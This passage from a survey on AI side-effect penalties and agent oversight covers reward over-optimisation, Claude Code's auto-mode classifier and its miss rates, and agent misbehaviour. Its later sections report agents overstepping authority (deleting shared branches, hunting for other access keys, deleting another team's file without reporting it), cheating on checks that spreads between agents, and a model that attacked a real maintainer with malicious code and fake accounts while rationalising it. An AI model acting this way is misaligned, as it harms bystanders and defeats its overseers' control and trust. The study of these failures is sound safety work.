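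Even that second aim has a known obstacle. A robot could build a helper without changing its own ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. The penalty applies only to the robot, so the helper can then gain any amount of power while the robot stands still.

Penalizing change without considering whether it is good or bad causes problems in ordinary cases too. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the penalty depends on the mass of the waste. An agent would prefer a process that releases 10 kilograms of poison to one that releases 100 kilograms of oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight does not help, because a high weight stops production and a low one permits the poison.

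The weight is hard to set even when the measure is sensible. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can skip the safe range. With the feature frequencies in the table above, lowering the weight λ from 0.045 to 0.035 would switch the system straight from the scalpel to acid.

### Penalties in newer agents

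Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is working. They keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace the auxiliary Q-values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. After each step, the weight changes by

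λ ← λ + η · (loss − α)

where the loss is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate that the developer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 clean steps to undo the effect of one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate is at most α, even in situations chosen by an adversary. The proof assumes that the baseline action is always safe and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it.

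The test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can gain points by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
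|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than without a penalty and earned about as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged what counted as a violation, so the figures don't measure how people would have judged the same choices. The method controls an average rate and learns from violations that have already happened, so in the hospital λ would rise only after a patient had died. Overman and Bayati therefore consider it unsuitable for very rare catastrophes.

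Recent work also changes how the penalty relates to the agent's other aims. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and penalises only changes for the worse. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a version of AUP above the task reward but below obedience, access to the off-switch and honesty. Because the ranking is strict, no amount of task reward can outweigh a side effect, which also removes the trade-off that allowed the omelette robot to break eggs.

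Agents that use software still often cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as changing the wrong item or writing to the wrong person. The rate was only slightly lower among successful runs, at 12.8%, so a high task score was little evidence that the consequences were acceptable.

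A penalty reduces such harm but makes agents somewhat less useful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do each other favours which can damage an absent team's work. Among favours designed as traps, a penalty lowered the share that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. Agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier changes seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant the same favours.

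Researchers have also applied the idea that irreversible actions deserve more caution to agents that use tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces this line of work back to relative reachability. *POLAR* (2026) scores how far an agent could undo each use of a tool. An action with an exact inverse can score up to 1, and one that the agent can only partly compensate for scores less. If cancelling a booking loses 20% of the price, the score is at most 0.8. Actions that use something up for good, or that have effects outside the system, score 0. The score depends on whether the agent can undo an action, so a harmless irreversible message gets the same 0 as a disastrous one.

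## Language-model agents that act through text and tools

A detector can't tell whether a language-model agent's output is harmless or disastrous without considering what it means. Most agents described so far choose from a limited range of movements or doses, so a detector can estimate how common each choice is. A language-model agent instead writes text, some of it for people and some of it as tool calls, which are commands for other software to send an email, delete a file or run a program.

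Almost any long text is new. If an agent writes a 100-word reply and each word has a probability of 50% given the words before it, the exact reply has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. Its score on the earlier scale, −ln β, is 69, while a five-word command that erases a shared folder scores only 3.5 if its words are equally predictable. Dividing by length gives both a score of 0.69, which still doesn't reflect what either text does.

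The same command can be harmless or harmful depending on context. Deleting a file is routine if the agent created it a minute ago, but a serious mistake if another team still needs it. A sequence of tool calls can also be abnormal even when each call is routine. For example, an agent might routinely open patient lists and email suppliers, but it should not email a patient list to a supplier.

Researchers have tried two ways to judge meaning instead of wording. One flags replies whose internal representation in a trained network is unusual. The other gives a second language model written rules and uses it to classify actions as acceptable or not.

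### Optimising a learned reward

The first approach grew out of a problem with training chatbots. People cannot rate every reply during training, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two replies people would prefer. If it gives the replies scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Scores of 3 and 1, for example, mean an 88% probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring reply. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot's replies score higher. Because the reward model only approximates human preferences, the chatbot can learn to exploit its errors, for instance by repeating itself or being excessively cautious.

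The classic study of this over-optimisation is by Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human raters, which let the researchers measure the true reward throughout training. It rose at first and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula that fits this curve:

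true reward = d · (α − β · ln d), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence of the trained chatbot from the original one, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 3 and β = 1, it reaches 7.4 at a divergence of 55 nats and falls back to zero at 403 nats. For any values of α and β, the gain disappears once the divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

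A developer cannot use the formula to decide in advance when to stop, because finding α and β requires measurements of the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* studied methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices between replies, and used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Quality again rose and then fell, and the same formula fitted well. Correcting for the chatbots' tendency to write longer replies did not prevent the decline.

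### Outliers inside the reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for over-optimised replies inside the reward model. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each reply X into a short list of numbers S before scoring it. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where Y is which reply people preferred and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards S for predicting people's preferences, and the second penalises it for keeping anything else about the text. The aim is to discard features such as length that happen to accompany good replies in the training data.

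The reference data consists of replies from the chatbot before reinforcement learning, when it had learned only to imitate examples. Miao and colleagues compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these replies' representations, and score a new reply by its Mahalanobis distance, the measure that Zhang and colleagues applied to an agent's states:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Suppose S has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2 in the reference replies. A reply that is 1 unit from the mean in the first number has a distance of 1, while a reply 1 unit away in the second has a distance of 5. If the representations are Gaussian, only 1% of reference replies have a distance above 3.03, so a threshold of 3.03 would flag the second reply but not the first. Developers can track over-optimisation during training by measuring the share of a chatbot's replies that exceed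 the threshold. This share should be about 1% when nothing is wrong, and developers can stop training if it rises.

Miao and colleagues tested this on four language models and fifteen datasets. Replies that GPT-4 labelled as showing common signs of reward hacking were consistently much farther from the reference replies than the rest were. Ordinary replies from the trained chatbots stayed close to them.

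They also used the distance as a penalty during training, so that the chatbot maximises

reward − γ · D(s)

and compared the result with a chatbot trained on the same reward model with a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged which gave the better reply, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Language model | Helpfulness: wins and losses against KL | Harmlessness: wins and losses against KL |
|---|---|---|
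| Llama 2 | 57% and 13% | 30% and 24% |
| Mistral | 51% and 16% | 33% and 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 51% and 17% | 32% and 28% |

The distance penalty was much better than the KL penalty for helpfulness and slightly better for harmlessness. This may be partly because a KL penalty discourages unusual words, whereas the distance penalty allows any words as long as the compressed meaning stays normal. Compared with the same Llama 2 chatbot with no penalty, the distance penalty made little difference to helpfulness (28% wins and 24% losses) but improved harmlessness (39% wins and 16% losses). Much of the helpfulness advantage therefore probably comes from dropping the KL penalty.

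The method has limits as a detector. The outliers did not appear in the representations of standard reward models, so developers cannot simply add the test to a model they already have. The evaluation used GPT-4 to look for known patterns of reward hacking, so it does not show how the distance responds to new ones. The compression also keeps only information that helped predict people's choices in the training data. If no comparison involved a reply that leaked a password, the reward model may represent such a reply as an ordinary helpful answer.

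Developers differ on whether to keep the KL penalty when they train reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In 2025, DeepSeek kept one when it trained its R1 model, while ByteDance left it out of its DAPO training method, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Both relied mainly on rewards from programs that check answers. This avoids over-optimising a reward model, but an agent can still satisfy a checking program without doing the task.

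### Rules about what a user has authorised

Developers of agents that use tools have begun to write down which actions are acceptable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such rules for Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, and many stop reading them. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model decides instead.

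Anthropic designed the rules around incidents from its own log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and it deleted branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A third agent lacked access it needed and, instead of asking, searched the computer for other access keys, which could have been meant for a different task. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve.

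An OOD detector would have little evidence for flagging these actions, since programmers delete branches and cancel jobs every day. The rules therefore treat an action as authorised only if the user asked for it. A request to clean up branches does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and the question "can we fix this?" does not authorise a fix. This test is close to the earlier definition of an unreasonable action, but it depends on what people have said rather than on a guess about what they would reject.

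The default rules also list more than twenty kinds of action to block, in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation;
- weakening security, for example by switching off logging;
- trusting unknown sources, such as code from a stranger's project;
- skipping reviews or changing things that other people share.

A short list of exceptions allows harmless actions that match a block rule, and users can add their own rules. The classifier must evaluate what a command would do, not how it is worded, so if an agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the program.

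### How often the classifier is wrong

Most actions never reach the classifier, because reading files and editing the user's own project are always allowed. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision on each remaining action, with a bias towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about it more carefully. Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' ordinary actions, real overeager actions, and artificial attempts to leak data.

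| | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from 850 to 40 but lets through more than twice as many harmful actions. Even with fewer false alarms, only about one alarm in six would be correct if one action in a thousand were overeager. A false alarm does little harm here, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, a person has to step in.

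The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, which leaves out actions nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the rules, but every rewording did more harm than good. Judging how dangerous a command is seems to be easier than judging how far a vague request extends.

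The classifier normally sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. When different inputs were compared, it missed the fewest harmful actions if it saw only the commands, but it also blocked actions that users had explicitly requested. Whether a deletion is acceptable, for example, can depend on what the user wrote an hour earlier.

Whether a miss rate of 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than running without checks, but does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of important systems. But human review is often not careful. Hyrax, a software blog, reports a later Anthropic test in which human testers blocked 14% of 1,053 dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed flat. Anthropic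 made the classifier the default for most individual and team users in August 2026, as it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

An outside test gave a far worse result. According to a summary in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers gave an agent 128 tasks, such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. The system missed 81% of the harmful actions and blocked 20% of the harmless ones. A language model did most of the labelling, and the tasks concentrated on vague requests, which Anthropic had also found hardest. The two miss rates therefore come from different mixes of cases, and neither predicts the rate for a user whose requests are vaguer or clearer than those tested.

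### How often agents overstep

Overeagerness is also users' most common complaint. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, and a language model labelled 43% of them as overeager, 17% as destructive and 6% as reward hacking. About a fifth of the reports described significant or severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about failures than about uneventful sessions, so the figures are a poor measure of how often agents misbehave.

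The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, uses controlled tests to measure how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one task, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

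| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, although all the agents faced the same tasks. Giving a capable model tools therefore does not make cheating at the higher rates unavoidable. The rates apply only to these tasks, and a model that rarely cheats when asked to tidy up files may behave differently under other pressures.

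An agent's behaviour can also depend on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents from six models, in which agents could cheat to pass an automatic check. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

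If half of a company's agents have copied the same cheat, such as tampering with tests, a detector fitted to that week's logs will classify it as normal. A rule against tampering with tests still applies, however many agents break it.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

Written rules can also go into the agent's instructions or training, so that the agent checks itself. An incident in July 2026 tested how reliable this is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, and these affected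 real people and organisations.

In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to accept it. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it targeted as simulated characters. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether this mistaken belief caused the attack. During long tasks, the model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They had the model continue its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the real internet.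 In separate runs from the same summaries, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

Correcting the model's false belief did not stop the attack, which suggests that the belief had not caused it. After about four additions of evidence of harm, the model usually answered that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. Also adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to three of 25 runs.

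Six of the seven models in this experiment, including models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked when they said this would harm real people. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, so its restraint may not carry over to ordinary work.

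The pattern has appeared in other AISI tests. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions in cybersecurity challenges and then carried them out. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Its monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

To see how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which an agent could attack an outsider. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

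| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
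| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same rate for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into or expected practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its command results were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models, which hardly ever attacked, were also much better at recognising that the challenge was an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement is real.

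### Constraints that rely on the agent's judgement

A rule such as "do nothing that would harm a real person" works only if the agent considers whether its actions would cause harm while it is doing the task. Depending on the model, 43% to 89% of the attacking runs contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

When the models did consider whether the maintainer was real, they tended to reach conclusions that favoured continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants have the same kind of file. If 60% of simulated maintainers and 60% of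 real ones had it, finding it would not change the odds that the maintainer was simulated.

Ordinary reasoning errors should fall on both sides, and Mythos 5 made more errors than less capable models from the same developer. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training that favours completing tasks causes it. Their evidence for this cause is indirect because they had no access to the training process. All their results come from cybersecurity challenges, where the task is to attack something, so the gap may be smaller in other work.

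If a model can usually recognise a harmful act when asked directly, a separate copy could check each risky step beforehand and block the harmful ones. But the copy's answer depends on what it reads. When Mythos 5 was given the original summary, which the acting model had written, it often answered that the maintainer was simulated, and more often the further the task had progressed. A second model that receives the agent's account of the situation can repeat the agent's mistake. Similarly, Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from the auto mode classifier because the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received those messages and the results of the agent's commands.

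A rule also tends to be more reliable when it depends on something easy to check. Finding out whether the maintainer was real took some investigation and left room for wishful arguments, but it was clear from the task that nobody had assigned the maintainer's project as a target, because the task named its target and the project was not part of it. Järviniemi and colleagues make the same point about GPT-6 Astra, whose attacks were out of scope even if everything around it was simulated. Ordinary software can enforce such a rule without any judgement by blocking commands addressed to anything outside a list, much as the shield on the water tank blocked the opening of a valve. Such a list would have stopped the attack on the maintainer, but it would not have helped the user who asked for old branches to be cleaned up, because the shared server was on the list and the user had not said which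 branches they meant.
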